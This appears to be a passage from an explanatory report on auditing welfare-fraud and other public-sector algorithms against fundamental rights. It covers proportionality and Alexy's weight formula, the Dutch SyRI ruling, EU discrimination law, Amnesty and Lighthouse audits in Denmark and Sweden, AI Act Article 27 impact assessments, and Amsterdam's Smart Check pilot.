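The measure has to pass every step. Auditors can contribute most to the suitability and necessity steps, for example by comparing how much fraud a tool finds with how much random checks find. Judges usually allow governments some leeway, which the Strasbourg court calls a "margin of appreciation".

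### Alexy's weight formula

The final balance looks the most like a hunch. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, argued that it has a rational structure, which a simple formula can represent:

W = I₁ / I₂

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with a right. I₂ is how seriously the competing right or interest would suffer without the measure. Each is scored 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. If W is above 1, the right takes priority over the measure, and if W is below 1, the measure is justified. If W is exactly 1, the decision is left to someone's discretion.

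Alexy's main example is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered damages a serious interference with free expression (4), because they might make the magazine more cautious. The first insult belonged to a series of joke birth names, in which the federal president was a "born Citizen", so the court judged the injury to the officer moderate at most (2). That gives 4/2 = 2, and free expression prevailed. The second insult was humiliating, and the court judged the injury serious (4). That gives 4/4 = 1, a tie, and the court let the damages for that insult stand.

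Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for such weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The numbers alone do not answer this objection, because a judge must decide that an interference is serious before assigning it a 4, and any three rising numbers would produce the same outcomes. Alexy concedes that the real premises are judgments, and defends the formula because it identifies which judgments a court must justify. The formula may also describe poorly what courts do. According to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, it does not fit the decisions in which the German court strikes down a statute, so criticism of Alexy does not necessarily apply to the court.

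The numbers matter more in the full version, which multiplies each side by its general importance and by the reliability of the facts behind it. Reliability is 1 for certain facts, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for claims that are merely not evidently false. Suppose a fraud tool certainly interferes with privacy to a moderate degree (2), and the losses without it would be serious (4). If the evidence that the tool works is certain, W is 2/4 = 0.5 and the tool can be kept. If the evidence is only plausible, W is 2/(4 × ½) = 1, a tie. If it is merely not evidently false, W is 2/(4 × ¼) = 2 and privacy takes priority. A good audit could therefore change the result, as could the choice of scale. If "serious" scored 3, the tie would become 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and privacy would take priority.

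### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several civil society groups sued the state over it, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in their favour.

When agencies and municipalities applied for a SyRI project, the social affairs minister could link their records in up to 17 categories, including work, tax, property, debts and education. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the linked files through a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone above a cutoff. One possible indicator was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. Analysts at an inspectorate then decided which flagged people warranted a "risk report". The ministry could keep a report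 for two years, and the police could ask to see it.

| Step | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Right and interference | Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life |
| Provided by law | Left open |
| Legitimate aim | Accepted: fighting fraud protects the country's economic well-being |
| Suitability | Accepted: SyRI was "not an unsuitable instrument" |
| Necessity and fair balance | Failed: the system was too opaque and the safeguards too weak |

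Nobody contested the state's figures, which included €153 million of social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion of welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had not produced results, but the court replied that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system was effective. The claimants also proposed stricter checks on new applications, but the court found too little evidence that these would make SyRI unnecessary.

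The state lost because nobody could check its claims about SyRI. It kept the model and indicators secret to stop people adapting their behaviour to avoid detection. It said the model was a simple decision tree with validated indicators, but the judges could not verify this. The subjects of risk reports had even less information, because the state did not have to tell them the reports existed. Without insight into the model, or other safeguards to offset the secrecy, the court could not conclude that the interference would always be proportionate.

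Those other safeguards were weak. Each agency judged whether its own data was necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The state had done one data protection assessment for the legislation and none for individual projects.

The court therefore found a violation without seeing any error rates. An auditor who is refused access can use the same reasoning and report the refusal as evidence that the state has not justified its system. But the court also said that using risk profiles does not in itself breach the right to private life, so a government could respond by publishing its indicators, adding independent review and trying again.

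The court also left open whether SyRI discriminated. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the claimants argued that this stigmatised everyone living there. The judges saw a risk that the model would make biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background. They could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk, again because the model was secret.

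The court did not rule on the claims of two individuals who had joined the case, because they had not shown a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Few people could show such a link if they are not told that a system has used their data. In this case, it took organisations to enforce a right to privacy that every person holds.

### What counts as discrimination in EU law

Under the EU's equality directives, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. The law allows few defences. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in US law, occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The party behind the rule can defend it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way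 to achieve a legitimate aim, so here too the case may depend on proportionality.

An auditor can sometimes prove direct discrimination with a design document showing that the system penalises a protected characteristic. Proving indirect discrimination usually requires comparing groups. If the figures suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the party accused of it. EU law does not fix how large the gap between groups must be. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met a British rule that required two years in a job before an employee could claim unfair dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice said this gap did not appear large enough to suggest discrimination, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for many years.

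*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, 2021) argues that this flexibility prevents anyone from turning EU discrimination law into a single metric. Judges decide case by case which group is affected, whom to compare it with and how large a gap is too large. The paper proposes conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point for evidence and leaves the verdict to the courts. To measure this disparity, the auditor compares a group's share of the people who get a bad outcome with its share of those who get a good one, first overall and then among people who are alike on some relevant factor.

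Suppose women are 60 percent of the people a benefits tool flags and 40 percent of the people it does not. Part-time workers make up 60 percent of the flagged people and 20 percent of the others. In both groups, women are 80 percent of the part-timers and 30 percent of the full-timers. The disparity disappears once the auditor separates part-timers from full-timers, but this justifies the tool's flagging only if the office has a good reason to be more suspicious of part-timers. A judge has to decide whether it does, because the statistics can only locate the disparity. In *Bilka* (1986), the Court of Justice held that excluding part-timers from a company pension could itself be indirect discrimination against women.

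### Amnesty's audits in Denmark and Sweden

Rights organisations usually audit from outside, so their conclusions depend on what information they can obtain. Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab spent more than two years investigating the Danish welfare agency Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), according to GIJN's *How We Did It*. UDK was reported in 2019 to have about 60 models for selecting benefit recipients for fraud investigations. It released redacted documents on a few of them and refused to provide data for bias testing. Amnesty obtained no outcome data, so its report *Coded Injustice* (2024) relies mainly on the models' documented design, along with other research such as a survey on women's shelters.

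One of them, "Model Abroad", scores how strong a person's ties are to each country. UDK uses it to prioritise people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. UDK states in its documents that the score does not directly identify fraud, but Amnesty says it still determines whom the agency investigates. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination by nationality, ethnicity and migration status. The argument does not need outcome data because it concerns the model's inputs. The same argument would be harder to win under the EU's race equality directive, which excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A claimant would have to show that the score tracks ethnic origin.

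Other models look for "unusual" households and living arrangements. Amnesty argues that these models could unfairly target migrants, disabled people and others whose families differ from the Danish norm. This is a plausible prediction about outcomes, but UDK refused to share the data that could test it.

Amnesty also argued that the system was a form of social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans, and called for it to be paused. UDK replied that its checks had a clear purpose, were proportionate and complied with the law, but Amnesty noted that the agency had sent no detailed evidence of this. A court that followed the reasoning in SyRI would count this lack of evidence against UDK, although the Dutch ruling does not bind Danish judges.

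Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes a study by that newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, with Amnesty as one of the reviewers. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select parents for investigation if they had claimed compensation for time off with a sick child. The agency refused requests for information for three years, but a supervisory body that had used the agency's data for a critical report in 2018 released the dataset. It covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random.

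| Group and comparison | How much likelier the model was to select them | How much likelier it was to flag them wrongly | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, against men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | Lower (1.08 times higher for men) |
| Foreign background, against Swedish | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times higher |
| No degree, against degree | Over 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times higher |
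| Below-median income, against above | Nearly 3 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times higher |

The case is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, which removes the obvious justification for selecting them more often, and every measure in the table points the same way. For people with a foreign background the measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS. The model wrongly flagged them more often, but each flag was more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports also found that they made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people who made mistakes in the random sample, so a difference in mistakes does not explain the whole gap. The largest gaps are by education and income, which the EU equality directives do not protect, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes social origin and property in its list of grounds.

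The data could not show which inputs caused the gaps, because the agency withheld the model's variables. The data also came in separate versions for each characteristic, so nobody could check how the model treated women with a foreign background. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) nevertheless called the system a clear violation of the rights to equality, privacy and social security, although a court would first have given the agency a chance to justify itself.

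The agency had its own fairness procedure. A group failed the first step if its share of the people selected was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of the random sample, the model could select almost four women for every man and still pass. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure and found that the model would have been cleared for use.

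The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that being wrongly flagged is not a disadvantage because a human always makes the final decision. This reply is weak because Swedish fraud investigators can search a flagged person's social media, obtain bank data and interview neighbours, and The Hague District Court had held that a risk report alone significantly affects private life.

The agency's estimate of fraud, which affects how much weight its aim deserves, was also unreliable. The agency counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate fraud, which was nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. A four-day threshold would have cut that share to just over 6 percent.

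Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) began an inspection in June 2025, and its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article. In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case that November, citing the withdrawal, without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). A spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* said that the agency had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring it back because employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. If that data is accurate, the model may have failed the necessity step as soon as the agency could get it. In June 2026 Amnesty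 called for a ban on risk profiling to identify potential offenders (Amnesty International, *Human Rights in Sweden*).

### Human rights as the frame for evaluating AI

Prabhakaran and colleagues want AI researchers to use human rights as a standard in their work, not only in court cases. They argue that Western researchers have built unstated Western values into systems used worldwide. Human rights are at least explicit, and people have claimed them in settings as different as indigenous rights movements and the Arab Spring.

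Fundamental rights also give auditors a way to assign responsibility, because states, companies and individuals all have duties. Campaigners already use the language of rights. Three of five sets of AI principles written by civil society groups explicitly used a human rights framework, whereas only one research paper among 138 papers and abstracts from the field's main fairness conference in 2019 and 2020 engaged with human rights scholarship.

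An auditor who followed this approach would begin by asking which of the affected people's rights are at risk. If a moderation system removes more posts in one dialect, it threatens that dialect's speakers' freedom of expression as well as their right to equal treatment. Fixing it might expose readers to more abuse, so the auditor has to consider readers' rights too. Language and religion would count as much as race and gender, which dominate research shaped by American law. The right to health promises the "highest attainable standard" of health, and that standard rises if AI makes good care cheaper, so the right could require governments to use AI.

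Cultural relativists doubt that human rights are universal, and other critics see them as a tool of Western power. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that although Western governments have used rights selectively, anti-colonial movements have used them too, and people from the Global South helped build the institutions that protect them. Others object that rights leave out animals or cannot express collective goods and distributive justice. Prabhakaran and colleagues partly accept this, describing respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. This seems right, since a benefits system could respect everyone's privacy and still pay poor families too little.

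Fundamental rights are also difficult to enforce against companies. Under the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should identify and prevent risks to people's rights, but the principles are not legally binding. An auditor who found that a company's chatbot gave worse medical advice in Somali than in English could say that the company had failed to respect the right to health, but a court order against the company would usually also require a national statute.

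## Rating risks to rights before a system is used

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies as well as public bodies duties about fundamental rights. Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk AI system. Courts mostly judge interferences with rights after they happen, but an organisation doing a FRIA has to predict them, so it needs a way to rate risks.

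### What Article 27 requires

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and one that develops it a provider. The duty in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It covers nearly all the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as education and welfare, but not critical infrastructure. Any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, must also do an assessment. An ordinary private employer does not have to, even though the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so it could use the hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 without doing this assessment.

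The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes
- for how long and how often it will use the system
- which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer has to finish the assessment before first use, but in similar cases it can rely on an earlier one or on one by the provider. It must update the information when it thinks something has changed. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems.

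Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected, to get anyone's approval, or to stop, however high the risk. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week window for equality bodies and others to comment, but the final text has no such window. Article 27 also does not require deployers to publish the assessment, although another part of the Act requires public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper by the consumer group CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards".

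More seriously, deployers do not have to show that the system works or that nothing less intrusive would do. The Dutch government could have described SyRI under all six headings without addressing necessity, the step it failed in court. Data protection law fills part of this gap, because the impact assessment it requires for high-risk uses of personal data must cover necessity and proportionality. The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from dpdenxarxa.cat, which combines the two assessments, covers both in its data protection part. Deployers may now copy the relevant parts of a data protection assessment into their FRIA or cross-reference them.

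### The new dates and the draft template

Deployers were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed less than a month before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

One reason for the delay was that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The lack of standards is a better reason to give providers more time than to postpone the FRIA. A welfare office doesn't need a technical standard to work out whom a system will affect, though without one it may get less information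 from the provider.

*AI Omnibus*, by the civil society organisation ECNL, opposes the delay and predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. They have an incentive to, because the rules will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a 2027 credit model for years without doing a FRIA. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

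The Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template follows the order of the six elements and guides deployers through them with questions. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need to do an assessment and when, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the template. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool.

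Public authorities that want to start earlier can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide divides the work into five phases. Michele Loi, who co-authored the attempts to map fairness metrics onto theories of justice, contributed to its questionnaire.

### Rating each right separately

Article 27 requires a description of the specific risks of harm but does not set out how to judge their size. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the EU has not presented a specific method for calculating risk.

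Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has done much of the work on a method. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, set out the key elements of a model template. A longer guide followed in May 2026, Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, written for researchers who apply for EU funding and for the ethics experts who review them. The guide is not official EU guidance, but its method is meant to be in line with the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes how it works:

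1. Describe the system and its setting, and identify the rights it could affect. An annex gives examples for 35 articles of the EU Charter.
2. For each right, rate how likely harm is and how many people it could reach.
3. For the same right, rate how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to repair.
4. Use these four ratings to place the risk to that right at one of four levels: low, medium, high or very high.
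5. Decide how to manage each risk.

The assessor does not turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights. The guide also discusses involving other people in the assessment, which Article 27 leaves out.

To see why averaging is a problem, suppose an ambulance service wants software that listens to emergency calls and decides which are most urgent. In tests, the software understands callers with strong foreign accents less well, so some of them would wait longer for an ambulance. For the right to life, the assessor rates the likelihood of harm as high and its reach as medium. Because death is irreversible, the assessor rates both severity and difficulty of repair as very high, and the overall risk as very high too. The last column of the table shows the numbers that someone might be tempted to add.

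| Right | What could go wrong | Rating | As a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | A caller dies waiting for an ambulance | Very high | 4 |
| Non-discrimination | Most of the delays affect people of foreign origin | High | 3 |
| Data protection | The service keeps recordings slightly too long | Low | 1 |
| Private life | A few staff see transcripts they do not need | Low | 1 |
| Good administration | Some callers get a late reply to a complaint | Low | 1 |

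The average is 10/5 = 2, or "medium", which sounds acceptable even though the software could cause deaths. The service could lower the average to 15/10 = 1.5 by listing five more rights with low ratings. If each right is rated separately, the service has to address the risk to life, perhaps by having a dispatcher listen to every call that the software marks as not urgent. That would reduce the likelihood of a death but not its severity.

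Separate ratings also address a weakness in data protection assessments. Assessors are already supposed to consider other rights, but Mantelero found that in practice they give those rights limited attention and justify the final decision in data protection terms. For example, an ambulance service could get its storage periods and passwords right without discussing who might die because of the system.

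The method still depends on judgment, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a risk is high or very high, and the labels give them no way to resolve it. An auditor can at least ask what evidence supports each rating, such as data on how often the software misjudged the urgency of calls from people with different accents.

### The Catalan tool

On 7 October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released free software that takes an organisation through a similar process. Mantelero led the working group behind the model the software uses. Rijo (2026) describes the steps in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. The user answers questions about the system, selects the rights it could affect and gives each right four ratings. The user then adds measures to reduce the risks, and the software recalculates the remaining risk. It can export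 the result as a PDF or Word file.

Mantelero's 2026 guide helps researchers and reviewers think through a proposal, while the Catalan tool gives deployers a form to complete. A standard form makes assessments easier to compare and shows auditors what risk the organisation reported before and after its safeguards. But the software can't check whether the ratings are accurate. APDCAT warns that "the results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". The program runs on the user's own computer and makes no remote connections, which protects confidential information but also prevents APDCAT from seeing what people enter.

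APDCAT presented the underlying model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, along with assessments of four real cases. Mantelero's university said these showed that the procedure could avoid long checklists. Later that year, an APDCAT official said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference. Organisations that also need a data protection assessment can still expect a lot of paperwork, since the combined Catalan template is 64 pages long.

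### Whether a right can have a number

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can calculate a risk to a right. Gasiola and colleagues cite Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who see rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. On this view, it seems a mistake to ask how much harm crossing a boundary would do.

Harm to rights is also hard to measure in practice. Someone whose data a company has exposed may suffer mainly from fear of what will happen next, which leaves no visible evidence. People also value the same thing differently, and the effects of one system can be spread over millions of decisions. Money is the usual common unit, but the Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in monetary terms. Courts do sometimes award money for a violation. In *Bindl*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data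 it had unlawfully transferred to another country. That sum was compensation for an unlawful transfer, so it does not show that the Commission could have paid €400 for permission to make it.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos also question whether risks to rights can be quantified, but they accept that judges have to measure how serious an interference is to decide whether it is proportionate. They recommend considering objective criteria, the interference's actual effects and how the people affected perceive it. This narrows the dispute, because even people who distrust numbers can agree that a wrongful arrest is a more serious interference than a misdirected letter.

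An ordinal scale such as Mantelero's ranks "very high" as worse than "high" but does not specify how much worse. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this kind of ordering is enough to make risk assessment compatible with rights. The missing distances are another reason not to average the ratings. Calculating the ambulance service's average of 2 meant treating a very high risk to life as exactly four times as important as a low risk to data protection, and nobody had argued for that.

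Ferrigno and colleagues propose assessing risks without scores. Their assessor works through "what if" scenarios of how people might use a system and asks which rights each use would promote or damage. The assessor settles conflicts between rights by proportionality, and the conclusions can change if a stronger reason appears. This is closer than scoring to how lawyers reason, and it would suit an unusual system. It would be harder for a regulator who may have to compare hundreds of assessments, and the formal model behind it is still future work.

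### Two ways to rank the same risks

The most obvious way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Gasiola and colleagues call the result expected risk. If a system can cause several harms, the assessor adds up the products:

Expected risk = P(E₁) × s(E₁) + P(E₂) × s(E₂) + …

Here P(E) is the probability of a harm E, and s(E) is its severity. Suppose system A sometimes leads to wrongful detention, while system B often makes people fill in a form twice.

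| | Probability per person | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrongful detention | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| B: filling in a form twice | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

By this measure, B is twice as risky as A. A "severity-first" regulator would instead start with how bad each harm is and estimate probabilities only for harms above some severity threshold. If the threshold were 50, the regulator would investigate how often A leads to detentions and set B aside.

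Severity-first ranking has the advantage of depending less on invented numbers. If detention scored 300 instead of 100, A's expected risk would be 0.3 and A would rank above B. It would be hard to show that being detained is 100 times as bad as filling in a form rather than 300. With severity-first ranking, the regulator only needs to know that detention is worse to put A first. It still has to choose a threshold, but that is a more modest judgment.

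The disadvantage is that assessors can miss common, minor harms. If systems A and B each process 100,000 people, A wrongly detains about 100 and B inconveniences about 20,000. Most people would still address A first, but small harms can also build up in the same person. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. An assessor could reduce this problem by rating the accumulated effect as a single harm. Mantelero's method also factors in how many people a harm could reach.

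Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act already implies considering severity first. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, regardless of how probable harm is in each case. The list of high-risk uses also starts from severe effects, and only afterwards can a provider argue that its particular system poses no significant risk.

They combine this approach with balancing, in which the lawmaker first weighs the possible damage to rights against the system's purpose, and then weighs the remaining risk against the burdens of regulation. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. This is a plausible account of how the EU sorted systems into categories, but it is less useful to a deployer filling in a FRIA, because Article 27 does not specify whether to start with severity or how to weigh the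 benefits.

### Risk hacking

That freedom lets organisations choose the method that gives the answer they want, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The ambulance service could do this using only correct figures. Suppose the software causes a serious delay in one call in 10,000 and the service gets 50,000 calls a year. The probability of a serious delay is 0.01 percent per call, but the probability of at least one in a year is over 99 percent (1 − 0.9999^50,000). The service could make the risk look small by reporting only the per-call figure.

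The service could also test very little. If it tried the software on 300 calls and saw no serious delays, it might report a probability of zero. But the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean 500 serious delays a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Here, the service would report the risk per call and per year, along with the highest rate that its tests could not rule out.

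If a provider decides that its system poses no significant risk, the system no longer counts as high-risk, and deployers have no duty to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The provider still has to document its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. Auditors should therefore check how the provider reached its decision before they conclude that a missing FRIA is lawful.

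### What a finished assessment can do

The organisation that wants to use the system carries out the FRIA itself, so a FRIA is better understood as a set of claims that an independent auditor could test than as an audit in the usual sense. Self-assessment can be too lenient, as it was with the fairness procedure of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency.

There is no evidence yet that Article 27 changes decisions, because no deployer has had to comply with it. The four Catalan cases showed that organisations could complete the procedure, but they did not show that it led any of them to drop or redesign a system. To establish that, researchers would need to compare organisations' plans before and after an assessment, including plans they abandoned. Experience with data protection assessments gives some reason to doubt that Article 27 will change decisions, since the Dutch state did none for individual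 SyRI projects.

Regulators can use a FRIA in ways that Article 27 does not mention. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. Where necessary, that authority must request the documents from the provider or deployer. Member states must also set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a deployer that skips its FRIA could be penalised, with the severity depending on national law. The authority can also order corrective measures under other provisions if a system endangers people's rights.

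Courts have not yet ruled on an Article 27 assessment. A judge who followed the reasoning in SyRI would probably want to see the evidence behind the ratings, and a deployer that had rated a risk "very high" and gone ahead without safeguards would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A completed form would not prove that the interference was justified. Article 27 also gives claimants no right to see the assessment, so someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm may have to rely on an equality body to request it.

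## One welfare system judged by each standard

Amsterdam assessed the human rights impact of a welfare tool more than four years before Article 27 will require such assessments. The tool, Smart Check, flagged applications that might need investigation. The city also tested it for bias, consulted benefit recipients and let journalists examine the model. Such openness is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves in use. Smart Check is therefore a good case for comparing the standards.

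### What the city built and found

In Amsterdam, caseworkers review every application for benefits and can send suspicious ones to investigators. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform caseworkers. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

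The model used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the data points, so staff can see what raised a score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives 0.56 as the cutoff for the score, which measured how "investigation-worthy" an application seemed.

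The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population.

For the first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged a 30 percent larger share of people without Dutch citizenship than of Dutch citizens, and almost twice as large a share of people with a non-Western nationality as of those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals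 more often than non-Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
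| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This made the model less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with suspicion. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. The city did not try to correct other biases. In its internal tests, the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

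The live pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's entry in the national register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely more likely than they were to find applications that warranted investigation.

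The training data probably explains some of the extra flags. If 70 of every 1,000 applications needed investigating, and the model performed as it did for Dutch applicants in the table, where it caught 44 percent of such cases, it would correctly flag about 31 people and wrongly flag about 240. Ordinary applications probably look less suspicious than those investigators had already examined, so the real share of wrong flags should be lower. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

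The city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Whether chance could explain the gap between women and men depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22 percent gap could easily be due to chance if the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if it wrongly flagged 30 percent. On performance, the Lighthouse account is easier to check because it comes with code and data. But the city ran the tests on its own computers, returned only totals for privacy reasons, and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

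In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, though some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

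### Sharing out wrongful suspicion

The city defined fairness by the second row of the table, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Needless investigations harm people, so the city wanted each group to bear an equal share of that harm. It rejected equal precision, the last row, as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) leads to the same metric through a decision tree from the University of Chicago. The user decides whether an intervention is punitive or assistive and, if it is punitive, which people should face equal chances of error. Choosing "everyone without regard for actual outcome" leads to the false positive share.

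In Baumann and colleagues' terms, the burden to distribute is a wrongful flag, all applicants have the same claim to be spared one, and the pattern is equality. This is a reasonable premise for a check that serves the whole city. But it counts everyone in the group, including those whose applications do need investigating, which can make the burden on everyone else look smaller.

The table's figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch cases and 47 percent of the Dutch cases were labelled investigation-worthy. Rates that high suggest that these cases came from the past investigations. If the city had cut wrongful flags from 17.68 to 13.70 percent of the non-Dutch group, to match the Dutch figure, it would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones. Those non-Dutch applicants could fairly object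 that the city had achieved equality only by averaging them with people who were labelled investigation-worthy. Equal false positive rates, the third row, would have answered that objection.

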